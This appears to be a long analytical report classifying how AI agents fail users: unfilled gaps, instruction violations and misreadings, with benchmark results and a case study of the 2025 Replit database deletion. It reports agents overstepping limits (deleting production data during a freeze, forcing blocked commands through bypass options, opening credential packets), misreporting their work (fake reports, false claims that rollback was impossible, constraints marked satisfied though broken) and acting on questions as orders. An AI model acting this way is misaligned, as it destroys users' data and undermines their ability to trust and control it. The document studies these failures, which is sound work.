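*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used seven versions of each of 48 tasks. One version is complete. In each of the other six, the goal, the context or the limits are either ambiguous or missing. Five models ran every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. Each run was scored on whether the agent finished the intended job and whether it stayed within the limits in the complete version, even if its own prompt didn't mention them. The results for the complete version and the three with something missing were as follows.

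| Missing from the instruction | Finished the job | Stayed within the limits | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| The context, such as which source to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| The limits | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The agents in the last row violated no instruction, because nobody had told them anything on the point. At worst, they filled gaps badly, although the row looks like almost universal disobedience and Huang and colleagues call these failures constraint violations.

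In some tasks even that is too harsh. One task is to find three meeting slots and draft an invitation. The complete version forbids the agent to open protected profiles or validation packets, and the description of the tool that fetches the packet includes a warning that it exposes credentials and isn't needed. The version with missing limits drops both and adds a line telling the agent to use any readiness or validation material "that appears useful". An agent that then opens the packet is roughly following its instructions. Because the researchers made all these changes together, the 4.7% cannot be attributed to silence alone.

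When told the limits, the same 20 combinations of model and harness stayed within them in 98.7% of runs. They finished just as many jobs when the limits were missing, so a user who checked only whether the work was done would have noticed no difference.

### Computer-use agents

In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) tested computer-use agents on a desktop system. They coined the term "blind goal-directedness" for a tendency to pursue the user's goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. On their 90-task benchmark, BLIND-ACT, agents showed this tendency in 80.8% of tasks on average across nine models.

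Only 30 of the 90 tasks involve a request that is ambiguous or leaves out details. Another 30 involve harmful content that the agent comes across while working, and the other 30 involve explicit requests that are contradictory or impossible, such as creating a 20,000-gigabyte partition on a much smaller disk. On the ambiguous tasks, agents set out to take the unwanted action 74.0% of the time on average, ranging from 56.7% for Claude Opus 4 to 90.0% for DeepSeek-R1. They fully carried it out in 42.6% of these tasks.

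In one of these tasks, the user tells the agent to run a script that should be in the current folder and that organizes files. The folder contains two scripts, and agents often picked one by its name without reading it, and all the files were lost. The instruction didn't specify which script to run, but the agent could have settled that by reading both. Its mistake was therefore a false belief about what the script did. In other tasks, agents made up an email address or the amount of a transfer. The missing amount is a real gap if the machine holds no record of it.

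BLIND-ACT has no clear version of each task to compare with the vague one, and its percentages are high by design because the tasks were refined in pilot runs until they reliably brought out the behavior. However, telling agents to pause and reflect before each step lowered the rate over all 90 tasks from 63.3% to 21.1% for Claude Opus 4 and from 84.4% to 44.4% for GPT-4.1, with smaller improvements for most other models. At least some of the guessing is therefore default behavior that a standing instruction can reduce.

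*AmbiBench* (2026), a newer benchmark for phone agents, does vary the clarity of the request. It reports that one agent, AutoGLM, completed 65.2% of tasks with detailed instructions and none with ambiguous ones. Some agents still met many of the individual requirements on vague tasks by guessing what people usually want, which made their work look better than it was. Fairy, which was weaker at carrying out tasks but could ask the user questions, outperformed the stronger agents when instructions were unclear.

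### Asking before acting

Agents could have avoided many of these mistakes by asking a question. In UnderSpecBench, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 44.5% of runs in Claude Code, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7%. The harness also affects how often a model asks. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own Codex harness but in only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after an analysis or a dry run. Ji and colleagues suspect that it asked more often in Codex because that harness gives the model an explicit way to ask.

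Agents asked more questions as the target became vaguer, but not as the possible damage grew. Ji and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because an agent that finds three branches fitting the description can ask which one the user meant. When an action is merely dangerous, the agent has no obvious question to ask, because no particular fact is missing.

Unstated limits are even harder, since the agent may not realize there is anything to ask about. Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers to their agents' questions would have helped. For each run in which an agent asked a question, they substituted the same system's average result on the complete instruction. By this estimate, success would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but would have reached only 3.2% when the limits were missing.

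Agents do not always ask the right questions. *iPrefBench* (2026) gives phone agents a history of the user's past behavior and leaves details out of the request. The agent can work out some of these details from the history, but only the user knows the others. The first kind resembles a choice that context settles, and the second resembles a gap. Even the best agent asked for only 44.3% of the details that only the user knew, and between 23% and 40% of agents' questions were unnecessary.

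Agents may act even when they have no description of the task. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) took moments from the middle of recorded runs in three simulated environments and replaced the task description with "xxxx". They kept the history and the available actions, and the prompt explicitly allowed the agent to ask for clarification. GPT-5.6 Sol still took an action in 81.3% of responses in a household, 36.7% in a science laboratory and 94.6% in an online shop.

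Agents were more likely to act when the situation had an obvious next step. In the household, GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 99.7% of responses when the next step was obvious, such as when it had just carried an object to a shelf, but in 28.9% when it still had to choose an object or a destination. In the shop, when every product option on a page is already selected, the obvious next step is to buy the product, whether or not the user wants it.

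Liu and colleagues think training may be responsible. A model that learns from recorded runs can often predict the next action from the situation alone, without checking it against the task. They fine-tuned seven smaller open models and found that, as training went on, the models gave less weight to the task description and more to what was currently in view. When the researchers swapped in a different task, models that had trained for longer were generally more likely to repeat the original action even though it no longer fitted. These findings don't show how GPT-5.6 Sol came to behave as it does, but they would explain why agents that know a lot about the situation and little about the goal tend to carry on.

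### Flagged and unflagged assumptions

An agent that doesn't ask can still tell the user what it has assumed. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTHABIT*, compared how 18 models handle 86 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip, and sorted their behavior along 23 dimensions, including what they do when information is missing. Most GPT and Claude models stated their assumptions, apart from some of the smaller ones. Qwen's and Google's models more often filled in the missing information without asking or mentioning it.

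In one illustration, an agent's travel plan assumes that the user has a car. The user, who relies on public transport, books a room based on the plan and only then discovers the assumption. An agent that flagged the assumption would have filled the gap in the same way, but the user could have caught the error before paying.

Flagging an assumption can prevent a mistake only if the user sees the flag before the agent acts. If Dana's agent writes "I'm assuming you no longer need March" in a plan that she reads first, she can stop it. If she reads this after a permanent deletion, it explains what happened, but she can't undo it. The agents in AgentHabit could search the web, run code, ask questions and submit an answer, so their assumptions mostly ended up in advice that the user could still reject. The study does not show whether the models that flag assumptions in a travel plan also do so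 before running a delete command.

Users cannot find out how a model typically behaves just by asking it. When Song and colleagues asked models this question, the answers matched the models' most common behavior on only about half of the dimensions. Another model labeled the runs, and it agreed with the majority of human annotators in 83.5% of the cases checked. That is accurate enough to compare families of models, but not to rank models with similar results.

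### Which models the results cover

The experiments span several generations of models.

| Study | Models tested |
|---|---|
| Shayegani and colleagues | GPT-4.1, o4-mini, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, DeepSeek-R1 and three others |
| Qu and colleagues (*Overeager Coding Agents*) | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, GLM-4.6, MiniMax-M2.7 |
| Ji and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini, DeepSeek-v4 |
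| Huang and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Flash, GLM-5.3 |
| Song and colleagues | 18 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Qwen 3.7 Max and Gemini 3.7 Flash |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.5-Plus and two smaller Qwen models |

None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026. UnderSpecBench has the most detailed results on vague targets, but it used mainly small, cheap models, so its exact percentages probably don't apply to current agents. The general pattern has persisted, since GPT-5.6 Sol also crossed unstated limits and acted on a task description of "xxxx". Newer models were not always better within a study. For example, GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4.1 on the ambiguous tasks in BLIND-ACT.

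More recent results suggest improvement. In its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as making unauthorized transactions or deleting data, in realistic browsing and workplace tests. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, it was also more likely to stay within its authorized scope. Neither result specifically measures what the model does when an instruction is silent.

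Better models should help most when the agent can find or infer the answer, for example by reading both scripts before running one, or by recognizing that a request to tidy up does not cover production credentials. They should help less with a real gap, such as which export Dana will need next week, because no file contains the answer.

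## Breaking an explicit instruction

In Dana's second run, she told the agent to keep march.csv, and it deleted the file anyway. Acting against an instruction counts as an instruction violation only if six conditions hold: someone gave the instruction, it was still in force, it covered the act, the model had it when acting, the agent read it correctly, and no false belief explains the act.

### The six conditions

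Each row of this table starts from the second run and removes one condition.

| Condition removed | What is different | What the deletion becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Dana gave the instruction | She meant to mention march.csv but forgot | A badly filled gap |
| It was still in force | She later wrote "I've copied March, you can delete it" | No failure |
| The model had it | Compaction left it out of the summary | A malfunction |
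| It covered the act | The agent keeps march.csv but deletes april.csv, which she also needed | A badly filled gap |
| The agent read it correctly | The agent takes "keep" to mean "keep until the job is done" and deletes the file at the end | A misreading |
| No false belief explains the act | The agent takes march.csv for a shortcut to a file stored elsewhere | A false belief about the environment |

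Users often change their instructions partway through a task, and an agent can also go wrong by obeying the old ones. If Dana lifts the restriction on march.csv and the agent still refuses to touch it, the folder stays too big. *StateWise* (2026) reports a test of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, in 240 conversations with changing constraints. The model followed 89% of the constraints in force on the first turn but only 65% on the eighth. After users withdrew a constraint, it still acted on the old one in 11% of turns. Asking it to list the current constraints before each answer made it perform worse, and its lists were almost always wrong. Larger models probably do better, but an investigator should still check which instructions were in force when the agent acted.

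The model had the instruction only if it was in the prompt when the model requested the deletion. A rule in a file that neither the harness nor the agent had opened does not count. Dana could fairly complain that the agent should have looked for such a file, but not that it ignored her.

Whether an instruction covers an act depends on the instruction's reasonable meaning in context. An agent told to "keep march.csv" breaks that instruction if it erases the file's contents, even though a file with that name is still in the folder.

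False beliefs need the most care, because an agent that breaks an instruction often has one. A simple test is whether the act would have complied if the belief had been true. If the agent deleted march.csv because it mistook the file for a shortcut, the false belief explains the breach, since deleting a shortcut would have left Dana's data in place. If the agent knew the file was real but wrongly believed that she had a backup, it violated the instruction, because she had told it to keep this file whether or not a backup existed. The belief explains only why the deletion seemed harmless.

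The belief also has to be about the environment. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was told not to invent personal information when filling in a contact form, but entered a made-up name and email address. The paper classifies this as a "false assumption" because the agent assumed that placeholder details were acceptable. But the agent was not wrong about the form or the website. If it really thought the instruction allowed placeholders, it misread the instruction. Otherwise, it violated the instruction. The paper's categories can overlap, so the label is valid under its scheme, but a count of its false assumptions would include some violations.

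### Weak and strong violations

An agent can meet all six conditions in two ways. In a weak violation, the instruction is in the prompt but has no effect on what the agent does. In a strong violation, the model considers the instruction and sets it aside. Dana's agent restated her prohibition in its plan, so she knows it had the instruction, but she doesn't know whether the instruction affected its later choice to delete the file.

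*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) found many cases that fit the weak sense. Kruthof gave seven models research briefs with five to eight hard constraints each, such as a limit on resources, and asked for a study proposal. In one condition, the user then spent several turns asking for improvements, with messages like "Make it more novel" and "Add one more component". After each of the first five turns, Kruthof made a separate copy of the conversation and asked the model there to restate the constraints. The models restated the constraints almost perfectly, but many of their proposals no longer met them.

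With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, models restated the constraints correctly but did not fully respect them in 7.9% (GPT-5.4) to 93.4% (Llama-3.3-70B) of runs. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%. These figures overstate the models' disobedience because a run counts if the proposal stretches even one constraint, and about nine in ten of the runs that Opus counted involved no more than a stretch. Human raters found an outright violation in 36.6% of the runs with repeated requests for improvement, compared with 7.7% when the model answered once. The outputs were also research plans, so the figures are weak evidence of how often an agent would run a forbidden command.

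The results rule out forgetting as the main explanation. But Kruthof notes that his probe shows only that a model can state the constraints when asked, not how much weight it gives them while writing. The models' own compliance checks suggest that many of these failures were weak. In 229 cases, a proposal departed from a constraint that the model's final checklist mentioned. The model marked the constraint as satisfied in 223 of those cases and never flagged a breach. The models might have knowingly set constraints aside and hidden it, but a simpler explanation is that they never compared the constraints with the finished text.

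To establish a strong violation, an investigator needs evidence from before the act. The best evidence would be a passage of reasoning in which the agent mentions the instruction, recognizes that the planned act conflicts with it, and gives a reason to go ahead. For example, Dana's log might contain "The user wants to keep march.csv, but deleting it is the fastest way to reach the target, so I'll delete it." It is not enough for the agent only to restate the instruction, or to apologize afterward.

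A poker example comes close to a clear violation. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had to write down its estimates and its decision rule before each move. In one hand it put its equity, roughly its expected share of the pot, at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. It then restated the rule, which called for a raise whenever equity exceeded the pot odds by more than 0.05. By its own figures it should have raised, but it declined, citing its hand's "marginal strength". The paper describes this both as overriding the rule and as an invalid inference from correct premises. The model may have seen that the rule required a raise and preferred its own judgment, or it may never have worked out what the rule required. Nothing it wrote settles which explanation is right.

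Even a clear passage of reasoning is not conclusive, because what a model writes before acting may not reflect what determines its choice. Behavior can add support. If the harness blocks a delete command and the agent then writes a script that deletes the file another way, the agent evidently registered the block, but perhaps only as a technical obstacle. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, points out that database tools often print instructions for bypassing their own warnings. When a tool stops a command, its message may end by naming the option that forces the command through, and an agent trying to finish its task uses that option.

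The difference affects which remedy might work. Repeating an instruction at the right moment could help an agent that failed to apply it, but would probably help less if the agent considered the instruction and preferred something else. When Kruthof had models review the brief again partway through, the failure rate fell from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen3-235B but hardly changed for Llama-3.3-70B. A reminder is therefore worth trying, but it does not replace a block in the harness.

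### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

The psychologist James Reason developed the best-known classification of human error after a mistake with a teapot. According to *Error Messages* (Darby, 2014), Reason was making tea in the early 1970s when his cat began howling for food, and he spooned cat food into the pot. His plans for making tea and feeding the cat were both good, but he carried out part of the second while he was still making the tea.

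Reason called this a slip. In his definitions, as quoted in the University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement*, slips and lapses are both failures in carrying out or storing a sequence of actions, whether or not the plan was good. A lapse is typically a failure of memory, such as forgetting a step. A mistake is a failure of judgment or inference in choosing a goal or the means to it, so a person can follow the plan exactly and still go wrong. Reason argued in *Understanding adverse events* (1995) that different types of error have different mechanisms and need different methods of control.

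He added violations after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. The operators first let the reactor's power fall too low, which was a slip. They then deliberately continued a test that the safety procedures no longer allowed. They did not fully understand the physics, but they knew they were departing from the rules. One accident can therefore include both an error and a violation.

Parts of the scheme apply well to agents. An agent that plans to delete may.csv but puts march.csv in the command has made something like a slip. If it chooses march.csv because it is the largest file, but the user needs that file, it has made a mistake. Liu and colleagues also found that agents tend to take the obvious next step even without a task description, which resembles the force of habit that put cat food in the teapot.

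Other parts of Reason's account fit badly. Reason measures an error against the person's own plan, while a contravention is a departure from someone else's instruction. An agent can plan to delete march.csv, do so without error and achieve its goal, even though Dana told it to keep the file. Slips are also hard to tell from mistakes when the agent writes no plan, because the command itself is the only evidence of what the agent was trying to do.

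Lapses are hard to apply to agents for a different reason. A person has a lapse when they know a rule but don't think of it when acting. An agent loses a rule in a similar way when compaction removes it from the prompt, but that failure is in the harness, not the model. In a weak violation, the rule is in the prompt on every call, so the agent hasn't lost it from storage, but there is also no sign that the agent deliberately broke it. Reason's scheme has no natural place for this case, which may be the most common one.

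Of the categories of human failure, violations fit agents worst. HSE and Reason both treat violations as deliberate, and Reason thought that explaining them required looking at motives and social pressures as well as how people process information. People break rules to save time, meet a deadline, show skill or look tough, and the benefits are immediate while an accident seems remote. An agent has no colleagues to impress, but its training may have rewarded finishing the task, which could produce similar shortcuts. That would have to be shown for the particular model. Even for people, the definition is not always strict. HPOG's *Human error and non compliance* describes violations as deliberate acts by someone who knows they are against the rules, but it also lists "unintentional" violations, in which the person misunderstood the rule, and these would be misreadings if an agent made them.

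Reason's practical advice still holds despite these difficulties. He doubted that harsher punishment would help much and preferred rules that are workable, correct, easy to find, and compatible with the quickest way of doing the job. HPOG similarly recognizes that some violations occur because nobody could do the job while strictly following the rules. Users can make the same mistake with an agent by imposing a rule that its software gives them no practical way to enforce.

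### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 an agent deleted a company's database after its user had repeatedly told it to stop making changes. The user was Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. He was building an app on Replit, a service that lets people create software by describing what they want. Most accounts of the case rely on his screenshots and the public posts he wrote as he worked.

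The project had problems before the deletion. Gil reports in *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session* that by the fourth day the agent was producing fake reports and overwriting real database entries with invented ones. On the seventh day it admitted to being "lazy and deceptive" and apologized for doing what Lemkin had explicitly told it not to do.

Lemkin had already tried to freeze the project. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the standing rules in a file called replit.md required the agent to get explicit permission before making any changes and to show all proposed changes before implementing them. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the first rule as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission".

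Lemkin also repeated his orders in the conversation, though it is unclear whether all of them were about the freeze. *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, published by his company SaaStr, says that eleven warnings in capital letters were. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes him as saying that he told the agent "eleven times in ALL CAPS not to do this", but the quotation follows a description of a database of 4,000 fictional people, so he may have been talking about the invented records.

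During the freeze, queries to the database came back empty. The agent then ran the command `npm run db:push` without asking. In messages that Lemkin later shared, the agent said it had "panicked" when the database appeared empty and had destroyed all the production data (the live data that the app used). The lost records covered 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. Lemkin posted about the deletion on July 18.

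When Lemkin asked about recovering the data, the agent told him that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway, and on July 19 he reported that it had worked. According to heise online, the app was a demonstration that contained real data, and Lemkin lost around 100 hours of work to the episode.

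Lemkin called the agent's statement about the rollback a lie, but it may have been a confident guess, because according to SaaStr the agent had no access to Replit's documentation about backups and rollbacks. The Stack found that the documentation available to users at the time said that a rollback reversed database changes. If the agent had no information about rollbacks, it should have said so, and Lemkin nearly lost the data a second time because of its answer.

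Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. He promised Lemkin a refund and said Replit would carry out a postmortem. Within days the company began giving each app separate databases for development and production, so that an agent working on the code could not reach live data. Masad also announced better restoration of backups, access to internal documentation for the agent, and a mode in which users could plan and chat with the agent without it changing anything.

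Access to documentation was meant to correct the agent's false statements about recovery. Separating the databases works whether or not the agent obeys, and Replit's later documentation confirms that the company now keeps them apart. The planning mode addressed the problem that Reason and HPOG describe. Lemkin had wanted to keep discussing the app during the freeze, but the agent he discussed it with could always edit it. On July 20, the agent broke the freeze again seconds after he posted that nobody could enforce a code freeze on such services.

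### Did the agent violate the freeze?

Lemkin clearly gave an instruction. Even if all eleven warnings were about fictional people, the rule in replit.md was explicit and general.

The instruction was probably still in force. It allowed changes with explicit permission, so the agent would have complied if Lemkin had approved the command. He said he had not, and the agent agreed. But The Stack notes that he did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and he may have asked the agent to fix something shortly before. Such a request would not have been explicit permission to run a command on the database, but it would make the agent's conduct easier to understand.

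The evidence is weakest on whether the model had the rule when it acted. After the deletion, the agent cited the rule in replit.md and restated it accurately, so it had access to the rule by then. But the session had lasted for days, and no published log shows what was in the prompt when the agent requested the command. The condition is met if the harness loaded replit.md into every request. If the agent opened the file only when Lemkin challenged it, the failure began with the rule's absence from the prompt.

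A code freeze is a period in which nobody changes a program's code, usually to keep it stable before a release. Someone reading the term narrowly could argue that it does not cover a database command, because database records are not code and running a command is not the same as editing a file. This argument would have some force if Lemkin had written only "code freeze".

It fails for two reasons. First, a command that applies code to a live system is very close to what a freeze is meant to prevent. Madden explains that "push" commands in common database tools change a live database to match the structure described in the code, and can delete data that no longer fits. (He works for a company that sells a safer alternative, and he does not establish which tool ran at Replit.) Second, the rule "NO MORE CHANGES" is not limited to code, and altering a production database is a change by any ordinary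 standard. Lemkin also referred to a "code and action freeze", which would cover commands even more plainly. That phrase comes from a question he asked after the deletion, but Fortune reports that the freeze had that name at the time.

The agent's later messages suggest that it had read the rule correctly. It said it had acted without permission and broken the requirement to show proposed changes first, and it never claimed to have thought database commands were exempt. An agent's explanation after the event is weak evidence of how it read an instruction beforehand, but the rule was simple, and none of the accounts suggests another reading.

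False beliefs were involved. The agent said the database appeared empty, and Analytics India Magazine's *Replit AI Deletes the Company's Entire Database and Lies About it* reports that the agent assumed the push would be safe. It may also have believed it was working on a development copy. SaaStr admits its own people never imagined that the preview and production versions shared one database.

If both beliefs had been true, the command would have run on an empty development database and destroyed nothing of value, but it would still have been a change without permission. The false beliefs therefore help explain why the records were lost, but they don't excuse breaking the rule. Even if the agent believed the database was empty, it could have stopped and told Lemkin so.

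It is also uncertain whether the command caused the loss, because none of these accounts explains why the queries came back empty. If the records were still there, the queries failed or looked in the wrong place. If the records were already gone, the command had nothing left to delete, and the agent's confession to deleting them was wrong. In either case, the agent broke the freeze by running the command.

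The agent probably violated an instruction, though it is not certain that the rule was in its prompt. The evidence supports violation only in the weak sense, because nobody has published reasoning from before the command in which the agent weighed the freeze and decided to break it. The agent's word "panicked" suggests someone who knew the rule and lost control, but the agent produced it when Lemkin demanded an explanation.

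### When instructions conflict

An agent's instructions sometimes conflict. Suppose Dana's CLAUDE.md contains the standing rule "Never delete data files", and she later asks the agent to delete january.csv. Almost any reader would take her request as an exception, because she wrote both instructions, the request is newer, and it explicitly asks for what the rule forbids. The rule therefore does not apply to that file, and deleting it is not a violation.

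A request to free up space is different because deletion would help but wasn't requested. The agent may be able to satisfy both instructions by compressing the exports, and if it deletes one instead, it has broken the rule. If only deletion would free enough space, the agent should report the conflict, because Dana may prefer a full disk to a missing file.

Whether a user can make an exception to a rule also depends on who wrote the rule. If the head of Dana's lab had forbidden deleting data files, Dana might not have the authority to allow it, however specific her request. Some rules also state what it takes to lift them. Lemkin's rule required explicit permission, so a general order to get the app working would not have been enough.

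Kruthof's experiment shows how easily a new request can lead a model to break an older constraint. "Add one more component" is not a request to exceed the budget, and a careful researcher would look for an addition that fits. The five commercial models departed from a constraint 282 times, and in only two of those cases did they openly try to renegotiate it. Kruthof thinks part of the effect may come from models adapting to the latest message. That cannot fully explain the effect, because GPT-5.4 received the same messages and kept to its constraints much more often than most of the others.

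A user's order can also conflict with instructions from the developer of the model or harness, which the user often never sees. Suppose the harness's developer has told the agent to make a backup before deleting anything, but Dana tells it to skip the backup because the disk is full. If the developer's instruction is a default that users may change, her order replaces it, and an agent that makes the backup anyway violates her order. If the instruction is a fixed requirement, her order does not override it, and the agent is right to make the backup or decline the deletion.

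To Dana, the two cases look the same, because in both the agent appears to have ignored her. If the agent mentions the requirement before it acts, she can free some space elsewhere or do the job by hand. An investigator who finds that an agent broke an instruction should check whether it was following another instruction, and which of the two had priority. A habit from training does not count as an instruction, so the agents that Tang and colleagues found following default habits against a stated preference had no competing instruction.

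The accounts of the Replit case do not include Replit's instructions to its agent. If Replit told the agent to keep the database in sync with the code, Lemkin's freeze conflicted with a developer's default. The agent should still have obeyed the freeze, because the app was Lemkin's and he was asking the agent to do less. Developers have good reasons to limit how far a user can extend an agent's powers, but few reasons to stop a user from restricting what it does.

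## Misreading an instruction

In Dana's third run, the agent had her instruction and accurate information about the folder's contents. It went wrong only because it read "before March" as including March.

An agent misreads an instruction when it acts on the wrong meaning and a competent reader in its position, with the same context, would have understood the right one. If no such reader could have worked out from the instruction what the user wanted, the instruction left the choice open, and the failure is a badly filled gap rather than a misreading.

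As with gaps, the relevant context is what the agent had or could readily have found. Suppose people in Dana's lab say "archive" when they mean "copy to tape, then delete", and a glossary in the project folder says so. An agent that responds to "archive the January export" by moving the file into a folder named "archive" has misread her. But the correct reading does not depend on what the user privately meant. If Dana types "January" when she means June, the mistake is hers, and an agent that deletes January's export has read her correctly.

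When two readings are equally plausible, as with the two ships named *Peerless*, a competent reader could not tell which one the user meant. By this definition, an agent that guesses wrong has therefore filled a gap badly. In one test in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), 111 requests named two possible steps without saying which one the user meant. The right response was to do nothing, but the agent carried out a step in 31 cases.

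*SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, includes a much clearer misreading. A user asked an agent to update a README file, the document that introduces a software project, but the agent started running installation commands. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word. Users who correct an agent this way evidently think the request was already clear. If they have to add something, such as which file they meant, the original request may have had a gap. This is only a rough sign, since people also repeat themselves out of annoyance.

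### Wittgenstein's game

In a note to section 70 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines that someone tells him to show the children a game. He teaches them to gamble with dice, and the other person objects that he didn't mean that sort of game. Wittgenstein asks whether the other person must have thought of excluding dice when he gave the order.

The speaker surely need not have thought of gambling to exclude it, because people mean a great deal that never crosses their minds. Lieber's householder did not think about the change from the soup meat, yet the servant had to bring it back. Nearly any adult who hears "show the children a game" takes it to exclude gambling, and would learn nothing new from the addition "but don't teach them to gamble." The instruction therefore had a correct reading that the dice teacher missed, which supports calling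 the lesson a misreading.

But the lesson could also be called a badly filled gap. Gambling with dice is a game, so the teacher understood the word. He also understood that the speaker had left the choice of game to him, and he chose one the speaker disliked. He may know what people usually teach children but think a little gambling does them no harm. In that case, he understood the sentence but has poor judgment about children. And if a speaker can mean things without thinking of them, he can afterwards say "I didn't mean that" about any result he doesn't like.

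The first view is better, because the order leaves open which game to teach but implies that it should be suitable for children. If the teacher had picked chess and the children had found it dull, he would have filled the gap badly while staying within that limit. Gambling is outside the limit. If he thought the order allowed it, he misread the order. If he realized that the order excluded gambling but taught it anyway because he saw no harm in it, he violated the instruction.

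Imagining how a competent listener would have interpreted the order before the lesson addresses the worry about hindsight. Such a listener would have said that the order allowed chess but not gambling for money, and the speaker's later displeasure does not change either answer.

Some games are borderline. If the teacher had chosen a card game with matchsticks as stakes, competent listeners would have disagreed about whether the order allowed it. No single reading would have been correct, so the choice would have been part of the gap. Context can also change what the order allows, since a family that plays poker together every evening might expect such a game.

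### Four kinds of misreading

An agent can misread what the user is using the words to do (for example, ask a question or give an order), what the words refer to, how broadly they apply, or when they apply.

| Error about | What Dana writes | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| The speech act | "Why is march.csv so big?" | Deletes half the columns to make it smaller |
| Reference | "Copy january.csv to the backup folder, then delete the original" | Deletes the copy |
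| Scope | "Delete only the exports from before March" | Deletes March's too |
| An exception or condition | "Compress the files, and delete January if the folder is still too big" | Compresses the files, which is enough, and deletes January anyway |

Each of these actions could have a cause other than misreading. An agent that deletes the copy of january.csv may have understood "the original" but mixed up the two folders, which would be a false belief about the environment. To establish a misreading, an investigator needs evidence of how the agent interpreted the instruction, such as a plan that lists "delete January" as an unconditional second step.

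*Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) points out that an agent working over many turns can carry an early misreading into its later actions. Once Dana's agent has written "delete January" into its plan, it may never reread her original sentence.

### Questions taken as orders

Philosophers distinguish what a sentence is about from what the speaker is doing by saying it. John Searle called these propositional content and illocutionary force, and *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) applies his terms to language models. The propositional content of "Delete march.csv" is the deletion of the file, and its illocutionary force is that of an order. "Did you delete march.csv?" has the same content, but the speaker is requesting information.

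*DRInQ* (2026) notes that a question can serve to warn, invite or insult. It can also make a request. "Can you delete march.csv?" is almost always a request, and an agent that only replied "Yes, I can" would be exasperating. Agents therefore have good reason to look for requests in questions, but they sometimes mistake a question for a request when the user only wants an answer.

Tang and colleagues list a recurring pattern in real coding sessions in which the agent treats a discussion question as permission to change the code. In one session, a developer asked "why is slide 2 showing landscape". The agent inferred that landscape was a problem, changed the shape of the slides and announced that it had fixed them. The developer replied "i want the whole presentation 16:9 landscape".

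The agent did not have to guess whether the developer's question was a complaint or simple curiosity. "Why" questions are often complaints, as when a diner who wants a new bowl asks why there is a hair in the soup. But the agent could have explained the cause and offered to change the setting, which would have satisfied the developer either way. The edit also did not fill a gap, because answering the question did not require any change to the slides.

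In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tested how often coding agents change files when the user only asks questions. They took the opening parts of 100 real coding sessions and had a language model continue each one as the user, asking only "how" and "why" questions, none of which asked for a change. Kimi K3 changed files in 31 of the 100 continuations, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6.

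These counts include some harmless edits. The model that judged the runs counted any change to a file, while a human reviewer ignored changes to comments or documentation. About 55% of the flagged runs would count by the reviewer's standard, an estimate based on only ten runs. Other edits were substantial. For example, when asked how feasible a change was, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied that it was fully feasible and that it had already made the change.

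One of Kimi K3's runs gives rare evidence of how an agent interpreted a user's words. The user had asked whether there was a better way to handle some software builds. The model wrote in its reasoning, "This is a question, but it might be inviting a solution". It concluded that the user wanted an explanation and "possibly implementation", and it eventually edited the file. It had considered the correct reading, that the user was only asking a question, but acted on the possibility that they wanted more. Strictly, this is a misreading, but the model also treated its doubt about the user's wishes as a reason to act, when it would have been better to ask.

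### The same request in other words

The opposite error is to treat a request as a remark, and indirect wording makes it more likely. A user who says "I can't find the March figures anywhere" usually wants help finding them. In *Lost in the Request* (2026), Chen, Dutt and colleagues tested whether indirect wording changes what an agent does when the task stays the same.

Researchers rewrote requests to email and office assistants in several styles. An indirect version conveyed the request through a hint, a need or an observation, and a formal version used complete sentences and no slang. A language model checked that each rewrite asked for the same thing, with the same names, numbers and expected outcome. Two of the researchers independently examined 120 rewrites and agreed in every case on whether the original intent was preserved.

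The table shows how the success of GPT-5.6 Terra changed on two sets of tasks that required it to use tools.

| Wording | ToolTalk (conversations) | WorkBench (email tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.7% | 90.7% |
| Rewritten, still direct | down 2.0 points | down 2.6 points |
| Indirect | down 22.4 points | down 10.7 points |
| Formal | down 13.9 points | down 12.2 points |

The direct rewrites generally made little difference, so rewriting alone does not explain the large drops, though making the requests more concise lowered scores on ToolTalk by 9 points. Two other models also did much worse on ToolTalk when the requests were indirect.

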